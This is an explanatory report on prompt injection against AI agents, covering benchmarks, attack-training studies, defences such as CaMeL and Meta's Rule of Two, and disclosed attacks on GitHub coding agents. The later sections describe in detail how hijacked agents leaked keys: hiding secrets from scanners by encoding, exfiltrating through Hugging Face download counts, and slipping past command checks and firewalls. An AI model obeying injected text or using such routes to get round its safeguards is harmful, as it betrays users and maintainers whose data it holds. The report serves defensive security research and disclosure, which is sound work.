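An injection can be worded in an unlimited number of ways. A team testing a login form can list the kinds of input that cause trouble, such as missing fields and unexpected punctuation. But an injection can be any text, in any language, that changes what the agent does, and whether it works may depend on the rest of the page. A team's 300 trials therefore cover only the attacks its members thought of.

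The product may also change during testing. When OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent in December 2025, it sent the new model to all users. This was good for their security, but a company that had tested Atlas the week before would have had results for a model its staff no longer used. The same can happen when a vendor changes a filter or a model's standing instructions, and customers may have no way to notice. A careful team would repeat its tests on a schedule, which multiplies the cost again.

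Teams can use a public suite such as AgentDojo instead of writing their own attacks, but its fixed attacks become less useful as developers train against them. GPT-5 Mini resisted one of these attacks every time, but some adaptive attacks succeeded against it. AgentDojo also cannot include the forms, customer records and internal sites that a particular company's agent will use.

Anthropic reports that Claude has reached the top of most public prompt injection benchmarks, as well as those made by outside research organisations. In 2026 it stopped reporting results on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because recent models scored too close to perfect for the results to distinguish them, so the benchmark is little help to buyers choosing between those models.

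### More training attacks, weaker agents

Vendors sometimes describe their testing by the number of attacks they found. A November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests that this number can mislead. The researchers compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

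Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The tests used 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

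A gap of eight tasks in 40 could be partly luck, but that is less likely because the larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other set-ups the researchers tried.

The researchers think the tools kept reusing the same tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by reusing it on one task after another. Both tools are designed to prevent this by rewarding variety, but they measure variety by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy their check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these near-identical attacks learns to resist a few tricks well but may remain vulnerable to others. The researchers do not claim that this explains the whole gap, and the two tools also differ in other ways.

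Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. Like RETA, it also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

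PIPETTE's training did not make the agent noticeably less useful. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. Under one attack, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for PIPETTE's agent. PromptGuard discards the whole document when it flags one, often removing information the agent needed.

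The four models in the study had at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), which makes them far smaller than the models in commercial browser agents. The researchers also had not compared their method of sorting techniques with human judgement. Still, the finding is relevant to OpenAI's approach because OpenAI's attacker also learns from rewards. OpenAI says its attacker found new strategies, which is more useful evidence than a count of attacks, but it has not published how many techniques the attacker covers.

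### Tests by governments, contestants and security firms

Outsiders supply attacks that a vendor's own staff might not think of. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the 24.4% result in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers, including Anthropic. The benchmark grew out of a public red-teaming competition with 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to make leading models leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The organisers selected 1,130 of the submitted attacks, all of which worked on many of the target models.

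The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The results for Opus 5.5 and the two Haiku models come from the Transparency Hub, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 7.1% |
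| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 83.2% |

On these figures, Opus 5 was ten times as resistant as the strongest GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so the comparison could understate Claude's lead. The attackers were independent, but Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and published the scores itself.

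The averages also combine very different rates for different kinds of work. Haiku 5.5's overall rate is 7.1%, but its rate is 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for using tools and 24.4% for controlling a computer screen. The last figure is the most relevant to a business that plans to give the model a browser.

People wrote these attacks, but the benchmark replays a fixed set of them, so it may become less useful, as AgentDojo's attacks have. Attacks reused from a public contest had already almost stopped working on recent Gemini models, though Kurakin and colleagues could still break those models with a new method.

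Security companies usually look for a few serious attacks instead of measuring a rate. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity showed attacks on five browser agents, which began with calendar invitations, emails or social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes how the researchers made the Claude extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and add files to the user's Google Drive. The extension could also get past two-step logins by waiting for the one-time codes to arrive by email. The Atlas agent ordered a cheap item from Amazon and then persuaded Amazon's shopping assistant to swap it for an Xbox. Of the five vendors, only Google fixed everything Zenity reported.

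These demonstrations and Anthropic's low rates can both be accurate. Zenity's researchers needed only one route that worked and could keep looking until they found it. The demonstrations prove that serious harm was possible in the versions tested, but they don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed or whether Opus 5 in auto mode would have stopped these attacks.

### Whether fraud is a fair comparison

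OpenAI's comparison with scams is also an argument for releasing the product. People use bank cards and email despite fraud and spam because the companies keep losses tolerable. A vendor with millions of users can notice an attack on one of them and protect the rest. OpenAI says it can copy techniques from real attacks, add them to its automated testing and change its defences across the whole product. It promises to make attacks harder and more expensive, but not to stop them entirely.

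The improvement in Anthropic's rates supports this case. Within one generation of its small model, an attacker's chance of success in 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%. Anthropic also argues that its tests are harsher than real life, because a real attacker does not know exactly how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. Attackers can practise on their own accounts, but they cannot reproduce a particular victim's inbox.

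The comparison is weaker for the harm from a single failure. A person will probably ignore a spam message that gets past a filter, but a browser agent may act at once on an injection that its defences miss. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can do much of what its user can in a browser, including forwarding email, sending money and deleting cloud files. A bank can often refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a confidential document after a stranger has copied it. Card fraud also appears on a statement, whereas the victim of a data theft may never learn of it.

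An agent's access can also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995. The policy generally stops code on one website from reading data from another, so a malicious page cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. A browser agent can see both pages because the user may want it to work across them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests that University of Washington researchers ran on seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site for the attacker. The browsers still enforced the policy on websites, but the protection now also depended on whether the agent resisted the injection.

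Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts regard prompt injection risks as "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can read unfamiliar pages and act on what it finds, and an attacker exploits the same ability. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told reporters that reinforcement learning helps a vendor adapt to attackers but is only part of the solution. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised against using AI browsers at all.

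Vendors can reduce the harm by asking for approval before an agent buys something or sends an email. This gives the user a chance to stop a suspicious action, provided that the request makes clear what the agent is about to do and the user reads it. OpenAI's logged-out mode gives stronger protection because the agent has no accounts to misuse, but the agent then cannot answer the user's email, change a booking or do most other tasks that require an account.

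## CaMeL: a design that limits what injected text can do, and what it costs

Filters and training aim to keep a model from obeying injected text. CaMeL assumes that some model will obey it and limits what can happen next. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and others, 2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

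CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the contents of emails, web pages or files. It writes a short program to carry out the request. When the program needs information from an email, web page or file, the reading model extracts it, but this model has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

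Willison had proposed the two models in 2023 under the name Dual LLM. The DeepMind team found a flaw in that proposal, and their main example shows the flaw and their fix.

### Sending Bob a document

A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planning model might write this program:

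```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The planning model hasn't received the notes, so the last line can't contain the actual address. It uses whatever value `address` holds when the code runs.

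If nobody has tampered with the notes, the reading model finds the title and the address, and the program fetches the file. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the email policy, which might allow messages only to people the user already trusts. If Bob is one of them, the document is sent to him; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose someone with access to the notes added a paragraph telling AI assistants to mail the firm's price list to an outside address. Even if the reading model accepts this instruction, it cannot open or send anything, and no line of the program sends a second message.

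A more skilled attacker writes in the notes only that Bob has a new email address. The reading model returns that address, and the program runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker. With Dual LLM alone, the theft would succeed. CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so the policy can treat it as untrusted, and the message isn't sent unless the user approves it.

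The attacker could instead change the title, so that the program fetches the price list and sends it to the real Bob. A rule about trusted recipients would not catch this. CaMeL stores its records as tags on each value, called capabilities, which can also list who may read the value. A policy could therefore block sending a file to somebody without access to it. But if Bob is allowed to read the price list, he still gets the wrong document.

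### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent's tool calls cannot depart from it. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted text can decide which one runs but cannot add a new one. Rewording an injection hundreds of times, which beat the defences in the earlier tests, does not help an attacker against this part of the design.

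Untrusted text can still supply false values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to his boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient or add a second message, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email, so the boss receives the attacker's words from the user's account.

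The policies protect against false values, using ideas from an older field called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) describes the field's two kinds of label. A confidentiality label marks how secret a piece of information is, and secret information should not flow to people without permission to see it. An integrity label marks how far the information can be trusted, and untrusted information should not influence important actions. When a program combines two values, the result is as secret as the more secret one and only as trustworthy as the less trusted one.

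A related system, FIDES, keeps a single pair of labels for everything its planning model has seen, so one suspicious email can make everything after it untrusted. CaMeL labels each value separately, so the address in Bob's notes is untrusted but a file name the user typed is still trusted.

Somebody still has to write the policies, and *SPA* points out that the protection depends on whether each tool's policy is correct and complete. A company might restrict its mail tool and forget that a calendar invitation also sends text to outsiders. CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) argues that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as a rule that the agent must eventually log out of every account it opens.

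Tags can also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes. Suppose a program asks the reading model whether a meeting is in person, then opens a map page if the answer is yes and a video-call page if it is no. An injection could make the model answer yes only if the notes mention a merger. Neither web address contains anything from the notes, so their tags look clean, but anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a formal case of this kind and concludes that tags have to follow the program's decisions as well as its data.

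The DeepMind paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. It says that writing and maintaining policies burdens users, and that people who see too many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

### The cost in finished tasks and tokens

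The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers also found it secure in their tests, but much less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The comparison used CaMeL's released code with an adapter, and a competitor's adaptation may not show a system at its best.

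Peters-Gill and colleagues got better results with newer models. They tested CaMeL on the 112 completable tasks in AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialised agents. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so these figures don't include the effect of policies blocking tasks or interrupting them to request approval.

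Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before the tool returns it. An ordinary agent calls the tool, looks at the result and then decides what to do with it. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output format, which they regard as a modest job that a developer does once per tool.

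When a user asks CaMeL to carry out the instructions in a document, better planning cannot help, because its planning model is not allowed to read the document. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this a basic limit of both CaMeL and FIDES. Such requests were also a problem for RETA.

CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens it needed without a defence, more than with any other defence they compared. Their own text-cleaning defence, which they later broke with adaptive attacks, needed about half the usual input tokens and 2.67 times the output tokens. The reading model's job is easier than the planner's, so a smaller and cheaper model could do it, perhaps on the user's own machine. The lost speed is harder to recover,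 and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the overhead of these methods makes them impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies increasingly build systems in which one agent hands work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

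The database agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent had its reading model summarise them. Neither agent's plan changed. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into an instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated this instruction as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected text in the summary and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The coordinating and notification agents were each secure by themselves, but the message between them again combined instructions and data.

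The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any system of this type with more than one agent and one source of untrusted data lacks the guarantee, even if every agent has it individually. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for instructions and another for data that its planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo they had split among several agents. Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra channel reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. The size of this reduction may depend on how the agents connect. In simulations without a language model, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that information-flow rules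 reduced usefulness less in densely connected systems.

### Using a computer without looking at the screen

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write instructions in advance for each situation that might arise. For example, the plan might be to check whether a cookie notice is visible, close it if so, and otherwise continue. At each check, a reading model examines the screen and answers yes or no, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

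The plans became much longer, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the average plan's steps never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, frontier models using the design kept up to 57% of their performance. Some small open-source models performed up to 19% better with it, perhaps because it made them check the screen before acting.

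Policies are much less useful here. A policy can restrict who receives an email because a call to the mail tool includes the recipient. But a click specifies only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers therefore left policies out.

They then tested their own design with an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and since nearly every browsing plan includes a branch for closing such notices, the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site without any step being added to the plan. One possible extra check compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and another uses a second model to verify the first one's reading of the screen. The team designed an attack to expose the limits of each check, and concluded that any defence against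 branch steering on a computer screen will work only some of the time.

### Simpler restrictions

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described in June 2025. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
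| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Come from the user and pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside content | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
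| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a complete program first | Change the content the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the search that the prompt produced |

Some of these designs have few drawbacks. A customer-service bot that can only send customers a link to their last order or point them to the right settings page needs only the action selector. To find this month's invoices in a folder, a company could use map-reduce. A malicious file could then at worst be mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

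Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks even less of developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three properties. The third property makes the rule broader than Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft.

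The inbox agent from the first example has all three properties, and Meta's example of an email bot shows how to remove one. The bot could read only messages from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help new customers. It could work without sensitive data, but then there would be little reason to connect it to a real mailbox. Or it could send messages without review only to trusted recipients, with a person checking the rest. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

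Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, recommended the rule as the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property, which this combination lacks, covers every system that matters, so an agent without it can change only things like a test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

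Fogel's broader objection is that attacks have worked with only two properties present. Poireault's report of his talk names no study, so it is hard to say which pair he meant. Some such attacks clearly exist. For example, an injection can make an agent that only reads and reports tell its user that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. Meta acknowledges these cases and classes them as less serious. For the pair that Willison questioned, Ayzenberg's answer works only if the developer has correctly identified every system that matters. A developer who considers a shared folder unimportant, when other agents take instructions from it, will believe that an agent has two properties when it has three.

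Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on the user's approval when their rules forbid an action. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the study to support auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. CaMeL should need approval less often than the agent in the study did, but users will still wrongly approve some of the hardest cases.

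### What vendors have adopted

CaMeL's clearest influence on a widely used product is in Google's Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the browser agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page. Parker says CaMeL and Dual LLM partly inspired this arrangement.

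Chrome isolates its critic from untrusted content, whereas CaMeL isolates its planning model. Chrome's planning model reads web pages, and Parker writes that this makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. An attacker can therefore still change the plan, and the user's safety depends on whether the critic catches the change. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, tells business customers that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". But the critic is also a language model and can misjudge an action, so it reduces the risk without providing CaMeL's guarantee.

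Other parts of Chrome's design are closer to fixed rules. For each task, a gatekeeper that does not see web content decides which sites are relevant. The full design divides these into sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type, and data from either group can flow only to the second. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, and the agent must ask before it visits a banking site. Google launched with a simpler version, without a separate list of read-only sites. Parker explains that it was hard to strike the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affected users' tasks.

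Anthropic has relied on models to check other models, as in auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans in August 2026. It also uses fixed rules for some tools, such as the web-fetching restriction that Ayush Paul got around. The defences that Microsoft and OpenAI have described for Copilot and Atlas are mostly filters, retrained models, approval requests and blocks on ways to send data out. In all these products, the model that chooses the next action also reads untrusted text.

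### Too restrictive, or not worth the price

One explanation for the limited uptake is that these designs remove what customers are paying for. People want a browser agent because it can read an unfamiliar page and work out what to do next, and CaMeL prevents the planning model from doing that. In the computer-use tests, even the best result lost 43% of a frontier model's performance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues intend their patterns to stop agents from handling arbitrary tasks, and doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Meta admits that its rule does not fit some highly sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to ask.

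The other explanation is that vendors could accept CaMeL's drawbacks but choose not to. This is more plausible for products with a fixed set of tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that three of the six patterns, including CaMeL's, suit an email and calendar assistant. Summarising the morning's email doesn't require sending anything, so a vendor could switch off the outgoing mail tool for that request with almost no loss of function. CaMeL's loss of 13.4 points is also modest beside the 35 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost with two of the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and those detectors gave no guarantee. The two results come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that CaMeL doesn't reduce performance unusually much for a defence.

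A vendor may also have trouble seeing what it would get for the money. In multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for the older GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn that these attacks were fixed and that GPT-5.5 might fail against adaptive ones. Still, a product manager with only those numbers would see fewer finished tasks, a bill for nearly three times as many tokens and no improvement in security. Customers would also notice the unfinished tasks, but few would learn that CaMeL had prevented a theft.

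Technical obstacles are probably enough to explain why browser and computer-use agents don't use CaMeL, but they don't explain why the maker of an email assistant would offer no restricted mode for customers who handle confidential files. OpenAI gave Atlas users something similar with logged-out mode, so vendors can sell a less capable but safer agent alongside the main one. If a vendor offered CaMeL as an optional mode and published how many customers kept it on, it would be much easier to tell whether customers or vendors are unwilling to trade capability for security.

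## Coding agents on GitHub: how three vendors handled the same kind of report

CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two both rely on a person to approve an agent's risky actions, but many coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, run unattended. Between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, researchers showed that any stranger could steal keys from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub just by posting text. They also found a related flaw in an OpenAI workflow. The companies handled similar reports very differently.

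### How a bug report reaches an agent with keys

A project on GitHub keeps its files in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or make a request, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. Both have titles, descriptions and comments. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can run a program whenever an issue, pull request or comment appears, as set out in a settings file called a workflow. Teams have long used workflows to test new code. Many now also use them to start an agent that sorts bug reports or checks proposed code for security flaws.

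The agent runs on a temporary machine called a runner, where it can often run commands. The project's maintainers supply the secrets it needs, usually a key that bills model use to their account and a token that lets it post comments or change code. The agent therefore has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A single issue page can be both the entry point and the exit channel, because the agent reads the stranger's text and posts its reply there.

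EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question, but many of these workflows start as soon as someone opens an issue or a pull request, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a victim to do anything. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request, but maintainers can override this, and some do.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three of these agents under the name Comment and Control. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Guan found the first flaw himself and tested the other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

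Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It copied the title of each pull request straight into the model's prompt and placed no limits on the agent's tools. Guan wrote a title containing instructions, and the agent ran commands that revealed the project's keys. It then reported the keys as a security finding, which appeared in a public comment.

Guan reported this in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November the company raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It also told him the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys and added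 security advice to the documentation.

Guan points out that another common command gives the same result. He would have allowed the agent only the tools that a code review needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, so he bases his view that the attack still works in principle on the tools Anthropic left available.

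Google's Gemini CLI Action answers GitHub issues. The researchers added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, and the agent posted its own key as a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. Other defences that change only the prompt did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

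GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had the most elaborate defences. Its Copilot Agent writes code to resolve an issue and submits the result as a pull request. GitHub removed secrets from the part of the system where the agent's commands run, scanned the agent's changes for keys before uploading them, and restricted its network access with a firewall. Guan got past all three. The secrets were still in the memory of neighbouring programs, which the agent could inspect. A simple encoding hid them from the scanner. The agent then uploaded them to GitHub itself, which the firewall had to permit. This attack did require somebody to assign the issue to Copilot, but the hostile instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display.

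GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and saying it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with extracts from Copilot's code showing that GitHub had built a filter to prevent exactly this. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, describing the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was exploring ways to restrict further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub published a security roadmap the same month that included a firewall for outgoing traffic and secrets that only certain parts of a workflow can use.

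The three bounties totaled $1,937. Their sizes had little to do with severity, since Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated critical and GitHub paid $500 for one it considered a known limitation. None of the three companies issued a CVE or an advisory, according to The Next Web.

The companies also had some warning, because Aikido Security had already described the same pattern in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google then patched.

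### Anthropic's three fixes

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, builds penetration-testing agents. He used the same techniques against the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the companies' own repositories and with default settings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) covers Meged's talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

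Meged attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a more general tool than the one Guan attacked. Anyone can start it by mentioning Claude in an issue, and Anthropic's default settings determine what it may do. Anthropic's documentation warns that attackers can get past the step that cleans incoming text, so security depends on the limits on the agent's tools. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, describes three rounds of attack and repair over about three months.

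In the first round, the agent could run certain commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code. Anthropic ran 23 checks on each command for suspicious characters and patterns. Meged found an ordinary git option that starts another program and contains nothing those checks looked for. He used it to get every secret in the workflow. In response, Anthropic removed the agent's general access to the command line.

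Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read files. It restricted the commands on a second list to the project's folder, but that list omitted some of the read-only commands, so Meged could read any file on the runner. Anthropic answered that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to stopping, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then showed that a reporting feature published whatever the agent had read, and Anthropic closed that channel.

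The agent could still read the files, so in the third round Meged needed only a new way to get the data out. Claude Code's web-fetching tool visits about 98 approved sites without asking the user. One is Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see its download count. Meged published 64 models, one for each character that could appear in a key, and had the agent request the model that matched each character in turn. Meged could then read the key from the public download counts. Ayush Paul's nested links had leaked a Claude user's details in much the same way.

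Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code and assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-54316. The Thai Red Cross Society's Thai-language security notice, *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026), dates the flaw to version 0.2.54. According to the notice, Anthropic says the attack requires untrusted text to enter the agent's context first. If the agent answers GitHub issues, a stranger can meet that condition by posting one.

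### Google's redesign and OpenAI's sandbox

Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post and more than three months before Meged's talk. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) lists its severity as 10.0, the maximum. The score reflects an attack that anyone can launch over the network, without an account on the target system or any action by a victim. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory to CVE-2026-12537.

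The advisory covers two flaws in the harness. In the first, which did not depend on the model, Gemini CLI trusted the project's folder when it ran in an automated workflow and loaded any settings it found there. A hostile settings file could therefore run code on the machine before the sandbox started. The second flaw was that Gemini CLI ignored the maintainers' list of allowed commands in the mode that approves every action, according to The Hacker News (2026). Automated workflows commonly use this mode, so an injection could make the agent run commands that the maintainers thought they had ruled out.

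Google had also tried to keep keys from the agent by giving its commands a cleaned copy of the runner's settings. But the originals were still readable in the program that launched those commands, the same mistake Guan found in GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to the talk notes, an attacker could use one issue to gain the ability to change Gemini CLI's own code, and then reach people who install the program. An attacker had already targeted users of the coding agent Cline through the same kind of workflow in February 2026.

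With Google's fix, Gemini CLI 0.39.1 no longer trusts folders automatically in these workflows, and it enforces the list of allowed commands even when it approves actions without asking. Google warned that some existing workflows "may fail silently" until their owners changed the list. Anthropic's block on a single command in Claude Code Security Review would have disrupted almost no customers, but it removed much less of the danger.

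At OpenAI, Meged examined a workflow that looks for duplicate issues. One Codex agent read the stranger's text and classified it. Ordinary code checked the classification, and a second agent with a GitHub token then applied a label. Both agents worked in the same folder. The stranger's text could induce the first agent to write a file there that Codex loads as instructions at the start of every run, and the second agent would follow it. The code check would miss this because it examined only the classification, which was correct.

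OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the code and made the sandbox read-only. According to the talk notes, it also added the instruction file to the sandbox's list of protected files. But the Thai notice lists no CVE or patched version of the product, and cites Novee as saying that OpenAI considered its sandbox to be working as intended. If so, OpenAI fixed its own workflow, but companies with similar workflows would have had no notice to act on.

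| Report | Severity | Bounty | What the vendor changed | CVE or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command, added advice to the documentation | None |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Not given | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | None |
| Guan: Copilot Agent | Not given | $500 | No specific fix described | None |
| Novee: Claude Code | Not given | Paid in several rounds, amounts not given | Three successive patches | CVE-2026-54316 |
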